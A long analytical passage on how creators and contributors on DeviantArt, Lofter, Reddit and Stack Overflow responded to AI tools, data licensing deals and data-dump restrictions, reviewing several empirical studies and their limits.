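Lin also asked whether better artists withheld more. Dividing the digital artists into thirds by their average downloads in 2020 gives falls of 21% for the top third, 27% for the middle and 16% for the bottom, but the differences are not statistically significant. DeviantArt had featured all of these artists, even those in the bottom third, so the result provides little evidence about how they compare with ordinary members.

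### Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom

In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026) studied a fuller reversal on Lofter and a change in the opposite direction on Graffiti Kingdom, a Chinese drawing site. The dates here come from the study's online appendix, *Platform AI Policies*. Lofter opened its "Profile Picture Generator" on 6 March 2023 and stated the same day that it had used open-source training data, not members' works. It restricted the pictures to profile use on 7 March and had taken the tool offline by 8 March. It published apologies on 10 and 16 March and promised a plan to protect creators. Graffiti Kingdom had banned AI-generated uploads on 22 February.

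Because each change reached the whole site, Huang and colleagues had no unaffected members to serve as controls, so they compared people who had been members for the same length of time. For example, they compared someone who joined a year before the launch with people who had joined three to seven months earlier, using those people's activity when they too had been members for a year. This method allows for members' usual loss of interest over time, but not for other events between the two dates, which here include the arrival of ChatGPT and the end of China's pandemic restrictions.

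Among 140,061 Lofter creators, posting fell by 23% in the first month, 45% in the second and 44% in the third, according to the study's Poisson estimates. Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a talk by Fu, gives a fall of "more than 15%". This smaller figure probably comes from the study's main method, which uses the logarithm of one plus the number of works and so understates the loss of uploads. If a creator goes from one work a month to half a work, posting halves, but one plus the number of works falls by only 25%, from 2 to 1.5.

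The main estimates of the fall are roughly halved when each month is compared with the same month of 2022 to allow for seasonal patterns. A test shows a sudden break at the launch, which makes a gradual cause less likely. A cause that affected all Chinese artists is also less likely, because it should have reduced posting on Graffiti Kingdom too. Posting there rose by about 19% in the first month and 13% in the second, although the second figure is only weakly significant.

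It is unclear how long the rise lasted. It faded by the third month in the three-month analysis, but continued throughout the six-month analysis, which uses earlier members as controls. Lofter's fall lasted for six months, with some recovery. On the logarithmic measure, the fall was largest in the second month, after the generator was gone, and about a third smaller by the sixth.

Huang and colleagues found larger reductions among creators who were popular, who also posted on other platforms, or who had expressed dislike of AI. This differs from Lin's result for better artists, but popularity varies much more across Lofter than among DeviantArt's featured artists. If popular creators also supply the work developers most want, the loss to training data is greater than the fall in uploads suggests.

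### Anger, fear of imitation and competition

Artists might post less because they are angry that their work is used, because they fear that a model will imitate them, or because AI images compete for their audience. All three would affect digital artists more than jewellers, so Lin's main comparison cannot separate their effects.

The Instagram result is consistent with anger at DeviantArt in particular. Developers can also train on pictures from Instagram, so artists who feared imitation would have some reason to post less on both sites. But artists who believed that DeviantArt was feeding their work to DreamUp may have thought Instagram was safer, so fear of imitation could also explain the result.

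Posting on Lofter fell even though the company had denied from the first day that it trained on members' works. Either creators did not believe the denial, or many of them objected to something else. Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort creators' posts about AI art and checked its results against those of eleven art students. The three main concerns they identified were replacement by AI, poor quality and copyright infringement. The researchers argue that creators took the launch as a sign of how much Lofter valued human work.

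In support of this, the Marketing Science Institute summary reports that only 7% of complaints concerned how the tool worked. The appendix instead defines that category as posts that mention the generator at all. The remaining 93% include complaints about Lofter's decision to introduce the generator and general criticism of AI that the launch may have prompted. The complaints come from people who chose to speak up, who may not be the people who stopped uploading.

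Evidence from another site directly supports the competition explanation. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, an illustration platform that labels AI images and ranks them separately. Illustrators who drew characters from franchises with many AI images, such as Pokémon, reduced their uploads more than others did. This competition was growing on DeviantArt before DreamUp existed. DeviantArt's chief executive told Popular Science that uploads tagged as AI-made had risen by 1,000% in four months. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, had opened to everyone in September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's release, so part of the 21% fall may be a response to image generators in general.

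Lin tested whether works lost attention and found no significant fall in views, downloads, favourites or comments per work in the Poisson estimates. In slides from January 2025, Lin concludes that anger or fear of future competition is the more likely cause. However, the test is too imprecise to rule out lost attention, since its results are consistent with a loss of up to about 24% of views. Lofter's generator could hardly have taken much of anyone's audience in two days, but images from other generators could have, and creators may have expected things to get worse.

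### Why posting stayed down

Lin's "after" period covers 14 months, and DeviantArt's original default was in place for at most two days of it. The 21% fall therefore reflects almost entirely what artists did after the company reversed the default. Because DeviantArt kept DreamUp, the fall does not show what a complete withdrawal would have achieved. Lofter is the better test of that, since the company removed its generator and apologized. Posting there had only partly recovered six months later.

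Lost trust is a natural explanation. In the earlier model, participation fell from 90% to 50% when contributors' expected chance of unwelcome reuse rose from 0.1 to 0.5. A reversal restores the old terms, but contributors have learned that the platform was willing to change them. If they then put the chance of unwelcome reuse at 0.3, participation recovers only to 70%.

Participation can also be 70% with trust fully restored. Suppose the estimate returns to 0.1, but so many people left during the dispute that those remaining get fewer comments and less help, which lowers everyone's benefit from posting by 2 points. A person then needs an original benefit above 3 to contribute, so participation is again 70%. Artists who built an audience elsewhere in the meantime might also stay away without distrusting the platform, and image generators kept improving throughout.

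Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking contributors what they expected the platform to do next, or by comparing binding reversals with ones the company could undo. Neither study does this, and neither includes a similar platform that kept an unpopular change in place. The reversals may therefore have prevented a larger fall in posting, even though they did not return it to its earlier level.

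## Reddit: paid data access, the 2023 protest and licensing deals

Unlike DeviantArt and Lofter, Reddit kept its unpopular change in place. In 2023 it began charging outside programmers for access to its data, which put several popular mobile apps out of business and led to a site-wide protest. In 2024 it sold Google and OpenAI licences to use its members' posts. Yet its daily visitors grew from about 73 million in 2023 to 130 million in 2026. This is the strongest case against the idea that contributors leave when a platform sells their work. It is weaker than it appears from the totals, because most of those visitors are not logged in and so cannot post, and because the main study of who left covers people who had lost an app.

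### From free access to paid licences

Reddit's application programming interface (API), which lets software request posts and comments, was free for many years, and both AI developers and the makers of mobile apps relied on it. In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use. According to *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025), chief executive Steve Huffman gave the rise of large language models as the main reason, since developers had been training them on Reddit comments for free.

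From 1 July, programs that needed more than 100 requests a minute would have to pay $0.24 per 1,000 requests. The charges could be large for an app, which sends requests on behalf of all its users. Apollo, one of the most popular apps, claimed about 900,000 daily users. If each of them needed 100 requests a day, Apollo would have owed Reddit nearly $8 million a year. Reddit gave AI training as the reason for the new prices, but it also had financial reasons to want the apps gone, since they showed none of its advertising. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that the closures brought Reddit an extra $16 million to $18 million a year from users who moved to its own app or website.

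On 12 June 2023, volunteer moderators made thousands of communities private or blocked new posts in them. The protest crashed the site. Reddit kept the prices and told moderators it could replace those who left their communities closed. Most communities reopened, and Apollo and other apps shut down as planned.

Reddit licensed its data to Google and OpenAI in 2024. The Google licence, announced in February, is worth $60 million a year, according to StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Before listing its shares that March, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. The OpenAI licence followed in May. Reddit's user agreement already allowed such deals.

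Reddit does not report licensing revenue separately but includes it in "other revenue", which also covers premium subscriptions, according to the trade site PPC Land. Other revenue was $140 million in 2025, according to Quartr's *Reddit (RDDT) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. Growth has since sped up, and other revenue reached $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35% on a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). That is still only about 5% of Reddit's total revenue, and a 6% fall in advertising revenue would cost the company more than losing all its other revenue. Reddit therefore has a strong financial reason to keep people posting, since its advertising depends on material that visitors want to read.

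### Who stopped commenting when the apps closed

Waltenberger and colleagues studied six apps, each with its own forum on Reddit, and treated anyone who posted in one of these forums between January and November 2023 as a user of that app. This gave them 9,125 people, who wrote 5.4 million comments across Reddit in those months. They compared activity in February to May, before the protest, with activity in August to November.

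The average number of these people active each day fell by 22%, from 3,263 to 2,548. Their comments fell by only 16%, from about 17,400 a day to 14,600, because those still active averaged 5.7 comments each per day, up from 5.3. In this group, at least, the most prolific commenters do not seem to have left first.

*Reddit Rehab* describes the 22% as users who left permanently, but the figure measures daily activity, which also falls when someone who used to comment every day starts commenting every second day. The dates of people's last comments show departures more directly. On 30 June, the day before the apps closed, 331 people commented for the last time, compared with about six a day over the previous six months. Another 4% of the sample stopped in the following two weeks, bringing the total to about 8%, although others had already left during the June protest. Unless the people who left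 had been far more active than the rest, part of the 22% came from people who stayed and commented on fewer days. The data also end in November 2023, which is too early to tell who left for good.

Some app users had said publicly that they would quit. About 75 of them were active on an average day before the protest and 41 afterwards, a fall of 45%, and their comments fell by 41%. The fall among everyone else in the sample was about 21%, so the threats were a sign of who might leave. But people who had made threats accounted for only 34 of the 715 daily users lost, or about 5%, so a platform that judged its risk by public threats would miss nearly all of the loss.

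Waltenberger and colleagues also looked for damage to Reddit as a whole. They counted the people active each day in the ten communities most popular with the app users, such as r/politics and r/nba. The average was 127,200 before the protest and 126,725 afterwards, well within normal variation. They conclude that the closures had "no discernible impact on overall platform activity".

This test could not have detected the direct loss of app users. The paper's estimates imply that the apps had about 1.8 million of Reddit's 73 million daily users. A 22% fall in their number would remove about 400,000 people, or 0.5% of Reddit's total. Daily numbers in the ten communities vary so much that even a 2% fall could have been chance variation. Four of the communities are about sport, and the American football season starts in September, so seasonal growth may have offset some losses. The result is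 better evidence that the departures did not lead many other people to leave.

### Why the closures say little about AI licensing

The data in *Reddit Rehab* end before Reddit sold its first large AI licences, so the people who left cannot have been reacting to those deals. Reddit had explained the new prices in April 2023, but departures peaked on the apps' last day. Daily activity fell by 34% among users of Reddit is Fun and by 13% among users of Infinity, although Reddit's policy on AI was the same for both groups. People who had to change apps often lost bookmarks, lists and settings, and some evidently decided Reddit was no longer worth the trouble.

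The new prices also made it harder for AI developers to use members' comments. Someone who objected to AI training might have welcomed them, at least until it became clear that Reddit wanted to sell access. In the earlier model, a contributor's estimate of the chance of unwelcome reuse could have risen or fallen.

Waltenberger and colleagues argue that most app users stayed because they could read the same content in the official app, and moving to another site would have been much more work. They also argue that moderators, rather than ordinary users, drove the protest, and suggest that the moderators' campaigning caused more dissatisfaction than the changes themselves. That suggestion may be true, but they cannot test it because their data record what people did, not what they thought.

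The 2024 licences are harder to study because they covered the whole site, leaving no unaffected group on Reddit for comparison. A weak reaction to them would not necessarily mean members were indifferent, because they had been hearing for almost a year that AI developers trained on their comments and may have expected such deals. Most Reddit members also have less at stake than the artists on DeviantArt and Lofter, since they write under pseudonyms and seldom earn a living from their comments. So Reddit's experience is compatible with the falls on the artists' platforms.

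### Questions after ChatGPT

Chatbots are the main alternative explanation for any fall in posting. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested whether people were using chatbots instead of posting on Reddit. They compared 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where members mostly share projects and photos. They counted monthly posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and in the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's release.

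Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%. This interval excludes the 8.3% fall that an earlier study estimated for Reddit advice communities. It also excludes most published estimates of the decline on Stack Overflow, though chatbots may have affected the two sites differently.

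Ibrahim and Zaki checked their method by running it at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect was zero. The results show that a long-running trend can easily look like the effect of a chatbot. After ChatGPT's release, posts in communities built on casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities, but the curiosity communities had already been losing posts at about the same rate for at least five years.

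For the informational communities, the estimates at the earlier dates averaged close to zero, which supports the main result, but they ranged from a fall of 12% to a rise of 10%. A true fall slightly above 3.4% is therefore harder to rule out than the confidence interval suggests. Large-scale substitution on Reddit in those first six months still looks very unlikely.

The main comparison ends in May 2023, before the protest. In a longer comparison, between 2021–22 and 2024–25 (after the licences), informational posts rose 24% relative to hobby posts. The researchers do not attribute this rise to ChatGPT, because Google was changing how it presented Reddit's content during the same period. Nor does the rise show that members accepted the licences. The licences covered both informational and hobby communities, so if they had reduced posting by 20% in each group, the comparison would have shown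 no effect. The gap between the groups can also be misleading, as it was during the protest. In the summer of 2023, when many communities restricted posting, informational posts rose to about 40% above their usual level relative to hobby posts, probably because more of the hobby communities had closed.

The study also counts questions rather than answers. Anyone can ask a question, but useful answers and well-informed votes require experience. Losing a few hundred regular answerers could therefore matter more for human feedback than gaining thousands of people with questions.

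### Total users and experienced contributors

Reddit's headline figure for daily visitors, which includes people without accounts, was 130.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 18% on a year earlier. PPC Land reports that only 52.6 million of these visitors were logged in, up 7%. These figures imply that more than 80% of the growth came from logged-out visitors, who can read Reddit but cannot post, comment or vote.

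The number of logged-in users tracks participation more closely, but many of these users only read. Reddit has also stopped publishing the figure, after telling investors in its July earnings call that the second quarter would be the last for which it separated logged-in from logged-out users (Reddit, 2026). EconoTimes later reported that the number of logged-in users grew again in the third quarter, but did not say by how much.

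Huffman gave better evidence that members are still contributing. He told investors that posts and comments per logged-in user had risen in the US and abroad, according to Webull's *Reddit (RDDT) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. The number of logged-in users also rose, so total contributions must have grown. Huffman credited changes to the feed for the higher contribution rates and said Reddit had made posting easier.

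This can happen even while a community loses experienced contributors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 experienced members each write 10 answers a month and 900 others each write one comment. That is 1,900 contributions a month, or 1.9 per member. Then 30 experienced members leave, the number of others grows to 1,000, and easier posting raises their output to 1.5 comments each. Membership rises 7% and contributions per member rise 8%, but the experienced members' share of contributions falls from 53% to 32%. A developer who bought the newer data would get more text but fewer answers from experienced members.

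Neither *Reddit Rehab* nor the help-seeking study measures this kind of change. Waltenberger and colleagues followed individual accounts, but they did not separate long-standing members from newcomers or good answers from bad ones. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to collect account histories, because their sample included communities for grieving people and survivors of abuse, where tracking individuals could expose their identities. A direct test would group accounts that were active before April 2023 by experience and past scores, and track how often each group answered over the next few years. It would also need to compare them with similar contributors on a site that had not sold its data.

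### Deleted comments, moderators and the quality of posts

Some members deleted or overwrote their old comments during the protest. *Reddit Rehab* counts deleted and abandoned accounts together, and the help-seeking study excludes deleted text from its samples, so neither measures how much writing was lost. Later buyers of training data can still get the comments left on the site by abandoned accounts, but overwritten comments are available only to those who had already copied them.

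There are some signs that moderators left. Some moved their communities to other services, including Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. Waltenberger and colleagues report that Lemmy's active users rose from 1,385 to almost 69,000 between June and July 2023, then fell to around 32,000 before growing again. These numbers are tiny compared with Reddit's. But moderators remove spam and enforce rules about which answers are acceptable, so losing even a few could lower the quality of a community's posts and votes. The Lemmy figures do not show how many of the new users were moderators, or whether those moderators stopped working on Reddit.

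The length of posts and comments in Ibrahim and Zaki's samples gives a rough measure of effort. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of posts with at least 200 characters of text rose from 54% to 75% in informational communities and from 21% to 42% in hobby communities. The share of comments above 200 characters fell from 47% to 44% in informational communities and barely changed in hobby communities. People do not seem to be putting much less effort into their writing, but length is a poor measure of quality, especially now that a chatbot can produce a long post in seconds.

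The researchers therefore used software to estimate how much of the text AI had written. The share of AI-written posts rose by about two to three percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. The researchers found no such difference for comments. However, their detectors could not reliably recognise comments written by two of the four language models tested, so AI-written comments could be spreading unnoticed. Even with accurate detectors, comparing the two kinds of community would not reveal a rise that was equal in both.

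### Fewer visitors from search

Reddit's daily users remained at 130.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, and the US number fell by 5% from the previous quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Visits from search engines were falling by more than a million a week in October, and Reddit warned that daily users could drop by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if this continued. Huffman's leading explanation was that Google's AI features answer people's questions on the search page. StockStory reports that Reddit's executives were already reconsidering the Google licence in July, partly because of the lost visits.

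Most of the lost visitors were not logged in, so their absence does not directly reduce posting. It could do so indirectly by leaving contributors with a smaller audience and bringing in fewer new members. The evidence so far is more encouraging, as a study cited by Ibrahim and Zaki found that Google's AI summaries raised comments by 12% in the communities that appear in its search results, with no detectable change in posts.

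Reddit also plans to test a version of the site that only logged-in users can see, in one or more countries outside the US. EconoTimes reports that the company expects this to give it more control over access to its data, and that it may lose some users. Contributors in those countries would have a smaller audience, and Reddit would be better able to charge AI developers for what contributors write. Reddit could compare posting there with posting in similar countries where the site stays open, which was not possible with the 2024 licences.

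## Stack Overflow: the OpenAI deal, deleted answers and falling participation

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, made deals in 2024 to sell access to its members' posts, as Reddit did. Reddit kept growing, but monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell from 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026, a drop of more than 99%. Most of that decline came before the deals. Some members blame the company's treatment of their work, but the switch to chatbots probably explains much more of the rest than the changed terms do. The deals may still have driven away some of the experienced members who write the site's answers, but that group is so small that its loss would barely show in the number of questions.

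### What OpenAI received

On 6 May 2024, Stack Overflow (2024) announced that OpenAI would use OverflowAPI, which The Stack's *OpenAI and Stack Overflow* describes as a subscription to the site's public data for training and fine-tuning language models. The announcement gave no price. OpenAI would improve its models with "enhanced content and feedback" from the site's members and show credited answers in ChatGPT. Stack Overflow would build OpenAI's models into its own AI tools. Stack Overflow had announced a partnership with Google in February.

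Stack Overflow was now charging for human feedback as well as text. On its sales page for the data, it advertises more than 58 million questions and answers "with feedback signals from users and moderators". Such signals include votes and accepted answers, which researchers at Anthropic had already used for free to train preference models.

The promise of credit was harder to interpret. The announcement promised both better models and credit for contributors, but did not explain how credit would work for posts used in training. A chatbot can name its source when it looks up a post and summarises it, but a model keeps no record of which post it learned a particular fact or habit from. In a separate notice to members, Stack Overflow (2024) said that the work was at an early stage and any specific promise might change. On Meta Stack Exchange, the forum about running the site and its sister sites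 where the notice appeared, downvotes came to outnumber upvotes by 1,065.

### Deleted answers and suspended accounts

Several people replied that they would stop contributing or post their answers elsewhere. In one of the most popular replies, a user argued that members had agreed only to uses a reasonable person could have foreseen when they signed up, and that nobody could have foreseen AI training. Others answered that the licence had always let companies make money from the posts. In comments preserved in Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Our Partnership with OpenAI*, a user called Gantendo objected that OpenAI had used the posts before there was any agreement. A moderator called rene replied that this was a matter between contributors and OpenAI. The moderator added that a paid licence would at least bring the company money from then on, and hoped it would give members a better site.

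Some members tried to withdraw their posts. Stack Overflow does not let people delete questions that have accepted answers and many upvotes, so a user named Ben replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. Moderators restored the answers within an hour and suspended him for seven days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*. On one sister site, staff asked moderators to suspend accounts that did this for 30 days without a warning, because restoring so many posts takes a long time. One commenter said moderators had treated mass deletions this way for years, whatever the motive.

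Chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. That comparison makes the protest look smaller than it was, because most people who use the site only read it. Losing a few hundred members with many highly rated answers would be more serious than losing a few hundred readers, and the figure doesn't show how much the protesters had written. It also leaves out anyone who stopped answering but left their old posts unchanged.

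### Copies that deletion cannot reach

Members publish their posts under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA. Anyone may share and adapt the posts, even for profit, if they credit the author, release adapted versions under the same licence, and add no further restrictions (jlericson, 2023, *The data dump diversion*). The licence is version 2.5 for posts before April 2011, 3.0 for those up to May 2018, and 4.0 for posts since then (Stack Overflow, *What is the license for the content I post?*).

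The permission is irrevocable, so anyone who already has a copy of an answer may keep using it after the author deletes the original. The terms of service also give the company its own perpetual right to "commercially exploit" posts, even after their authors remove them. Members have argued about whether this right frees the company from crediting authors. They have also noticed that the terms before 2018 seemed to let the company use posts only as needed to run the service. Old and new posts may therefore have been submitted under different terms, although the company sells them together.

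Deleting an answer in May 2024 could not remove it from copies people had already downloaded or from models already trained on it. The company had offered free downloads of the whole archive, known as data dumps, since at least 2009, and developers had trained well-known models on them. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that Stack Exchange data were a core part of the training material for Meta's LLaMA and for models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text.

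Researchers could measure how much the protest permanently removed by comparing data dumps from before and after it. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, compared two earlier dumps for 170 of Stack Overflow's sister sites. Of 3.55 million answers in the September 2023 dump, 4,663 (about 0.13%) were gone by April 2024. This is a rough baseline for the seven months just before the protest. A much higher rate on Stack Overflow after May 2024 would suggest that some protesters succeeded.

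### The fight over the data dump

The dispute over OpenAI followed another about Stack Overflow's data dumps, which are free downloads of members' posts. In *Attribution Required* (2009), the company described the posts as "intended to be shared and remixed" and offered the dump as a convenience. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, hosted the dump from 2014, so the public copy no longer depended on the company.

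On 28 March 2023, Chandrasekar ordered a database engineer to stop the uploads. The engineer, who posts as AMtwo, later published part of their conversation. AMtwo had warned that members would notice a missing dump and advised the company to explain the decision first. Chandrasekar replied that they could make a plan with the community team in the coming weeks. The company laid AMtwo off on 10 May, and members discovered the missing dump on 7 June, shortly after moderators went on strike over the company's rules on AI-written posts.

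The chief technology officer, Jody Bailey, said the company had stopped the dump while it worked out how to keep AI developers from misusing the data. Philippe Beaudette, vice president of community, said the company had only ever meant to pause it. AMtwo disputes this because they had understood that Chandrasekar wanted to end it. The dump returned within days. According to jlericson, a former employee, the company's engineers helped get the decision reversed.

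On 12 July 2024, two months after the OpenAI announcement, the company made a more lasting change. It stopped uploading its data to the Internet Archive and required people to log in and download each site's data separately. *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process* (mjtsai, 2024) quotes Beaudette's main reason, which was to put "commercial pressure on LLM manufacturers" to become paying partners. The first version of the download form required people to promise not to use the file commercially or pass it on. Members objected that CC BY-SA allows both commercial use and redistribution, and forbids extra restrictions. Under the revised form, quoted in Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*, the file is for projects that do not include training a language model, and anyone who distributes it for such training may lose access to future downloads.

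Journeyman Geek, one of the moderators who had seen earlier, stricter plans, called the result "more of a series of potholes and speedbumps than a brick wall", according to Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*. This has proved accurate so far. Volunteers download the separate files and publish them together, and Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) puts the whole network back on the Internet Archive. But the unofficial copies depend on files that the company can alter. In *Fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*, members describe finding invented posts in the official files, including one about a non-existent database program called SQL Server 2027. The volunteers who publish the dumps believe these were watermarks, false entries that reveal where a copy came from.

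In December 2024 the company also began telling all web crawlers not on an approved list to stay away. Its director of reliability engineering, elo, wrote that automated copying had grown by a million requests a day over the previous year. Members replied that only honest operators would follow the instruction.

Many members opposed these restrictions even though they made it harder to train AI on the site's content without paying. Their opposition does not fit the simple model of contribution used earlier, in which people lose something when a developer reuses their work. Many Stack Overflow members had contributed because anyone could reuse their work, and they lost something when the company restricted this shared resource and sold access to it. A platform that blocks AI developers to charge them can therefore offend both contributors who dislike AI training and those who dislike paywalls.

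### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The number of new posts on Stack Overflow was falling long before ChatGPT or the OpenAI deal. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) counted about 110,000 questions and answers a week in early 2016 and 60,000 in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. Six months after the release, there were about 40,000. They report that weekly posts had previously fallen by 7,000 each year. At that rate, the drop after ChatGPT's release equals nearly three years of decline, although they give it as more than five.

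By mid-2023, nearly a year before the OpenAI deal, the site had already lost almost two-thirds of its 2016 activity, so the deal cannot have caused that loss.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate how much of the decline ChatGPT caused. They compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose members had less use for ChatGPT or less access to it. Two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics. The other two were Stack Overflow's Russian edition and Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers, chosen because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The researchers also allowed for a different long-term trend at each site, so the decline that began before ChatGPT should not count as its effect.

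Posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to the other sites (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 25%). The effect grew over time and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. These estimates may be too low, because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through VPNs, and because ChatGPT may have drawn away a few mathematics questions even though it was poor at mathematics.

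The timing makes changed terms an unlikely cause of this decline. Wired reported on 20 April 2023 that Stack Overflow planned to charge AI developers, and members learned in June that the data dump was missing. Nearly all of the measured effect had appeared before either event.

Burtch, Lee and Chen reached a similar conclusion in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024). Questions about subjects that ChatGPT handled well fell most, and the fall was concentrated among newer members. They found no comparable fall in Reddit's programming communities, which fits the later study of help-seeking there.

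### Votes and the remaining questions

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT had displaced only repetitive or careless posts, a loss that would matter less for training. They counted the upvotes and downvotes that posts received in their first five weeks. The average numbers of each hardly changed, which the researchers take as evidence that good posts disappeared along with bad ones.

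Votes per post are an uncertain measure of quality on a shrinking site. If voters leave as fast as posters do, the average can stay level even if the quality of posts changes. The result does show that human feedback fell along with the text. When posts drop from 60,000 a week to 40,000 and votes per post stay the same, votes on new posts also fall by a third.

To see which kinds of questions remained, Han and colleagues sampled 30 Python-tagged questions a day, 54,600 in all, from the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after it. They used a language model to sort the questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. Basic questions fell from an average of about 33% of the sample before the release to 6.7% three years later, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%.

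These are shares of a shrinking total, so advanced questions became a larger part of the site without necessarily becoming more numerous. Han and colleagues estimate that the number of questions across 30 programming languages fell to about 80% below its earlier trend. Suppose members would otherwise have asked 100 Python questions, 33 basic and 15 advanced. With an 80% fall, they ask 20, of which about one is basic and 11 are advanced, so basic questions fall by 96% and advanced ones by 28%. Python probably lost more than the average language, so the true fall in advanced questions may be larger.

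The classification is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Four people first sorted 324 questions by hand, and the researchers tested the language model against the 124 on which all four agreed, presumably the clearest cases. A second measure, which counts the branches and loops in the code members post, rose by only about 5% across 13 languages, which indicates a milder change in the same direction.

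Even so, the pattern looks like people substituting AI models for the site. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in subjects where Stack Overflow already had a large archive, which a model trained on that archive should answer best. Anger about data sales is unlikely to have reduced beginners' questions in particular, such as those about Python loops, because people asking their first question have no past posts to feel protective about.

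### Looking for an effect of the deal

It is hard to tell from the studies of ChatGPT how long-time answer writers, who had the most reason to resent the deal, reacted to it. The data used by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues end in June 2023, before the deal. Han and colleagues cover May 2024, but they study questions, not answers, and test only for a change at ChatGPT's release. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow*, attribute a slight dip in posts about OpenAI's programming tools in 2024 partly to "tensions within the community". They compared yearly totals and had no unaffected group for comparison, so they could not test this explanation.

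A rough calculation suggests that the deal explains little of the long-term fall in questions. If it permanently reduced questions by 20%, about the size of the fall that Lin measured on DeviantArt, members would have asked about 1,800 questions in July 2026 without the deal, instead of 1,442. The site would still have lost 99% of its 2014 volume. Only an effect many times larger than any measured on the artists' platforms would change this conclusion.

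The number of answers might show a different pattern, but it falls when there are fewer questions. A better measure would be how often an experienced member answers an open question in their usual subject. For example, a member might see 50 suitable questions a week in April 2024 and answer 10, then see 40 a week in June and answer 8. The rate is 20% in both months, so the member is as willing to answer as before. If the member instead answered 4 in June, the rate would have halved, and a shortage of questions could not explain the drop.

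Even this measure would need a comparison group, because OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4o, a week after the announcement and offered it to free users too. Researchers could compare members who were equally active in early 2024 but had very different amounts of old work in the archive. GPT-4o should affect both groups similarly, but if the deal offended people because of what they had already given, those with more old answers should cut back further. Matching on recent activity would avoid the unequal starting point that weakens the Unsplash study. The comparison could cover only about nine weeks, because it would have to end by 12 July, when Stack Overflow announced the new dump process.

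As with Reddit's licences, a small effect could mean only that members had expected the deal, and some may have stopped posting before May 2024. AMtwo wrote that summer that high-reputation members had "already stopped posting on the site", but gave no figures. Researchers could check this claim because the public data include each post's date and author.

### Whether AI exhausts its own source

In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans concluded that AI is unlikely to eventually run short of new human material because chatbots that learn from volunteers take away their reason to contribute. In his model, people contribute because they want a shared resource to be good, but each of them would prefer somebody else to do the work. An AI trained on their contributions can add similar ones, which increases people's incentive to supply the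 contributions that take more effort. The combined quality of human and AI contributions ends up higher than with humans alone.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the intuition. A member has time for one answer and values each newly solved problem at 5 points. Effort subtracts 1 point for a routine answer and 4 for a difficult one, leaving a gain of 4 or 1, so the member writes the routine answer. Once an AI supplies routine answers, another one solves no new problem, so the member writes the difficult answer, which still gains 1 point.

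The result depends on the difficult answer being worth the effort. If the effort is 6, the member gains nothing by writing the answer and stops contributing. People may also contribute for reputation or the pleasure of being thanked, and they get less of both when readers take their questions to a chatbot.

Stack Overflow partly fits Gans's account. The remaining questions are harder, as expected if people concentrated on what AI could not yet do. But in Gans's model AI adds to the shared resource, and Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of the chatbot's release. The answers that replaced Stack Overflow posts are in private conversations, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that only the chatbot's owner can learn from those. AI developers as a group may therefore keep a supply of human questions and corrections even as the public loses its own.

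### Model-written answers in the archive

Some AI-written text entered the archive despite the ban. Liu measured how often 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore", appeared in 3.8 million answers on the 170 sister sites. Liu excluded Stack Overflow itself because it would have dominated the results. From the second quarter of 2023, the words were about 14% more common than expected from their earlier trend. To test whether ordinary drift in language could explain this, Liu made 1,000 lists of other words with similar frequencies. The largest rise among those lists was about 7%.

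Before ChatGPT, 5.6% of answers contained at least one of the words, and a 14% increase brings this to about 6.4%. Models could have produced this increase without writing 14% of the answers. If, say, 30% of model-written answers contained one of the words, models would need to have written only about 3% of all answers. The true share could be higher or lower, because Liu could not observe who used a model. Some people may also have picked up the words from chatbots' answers.

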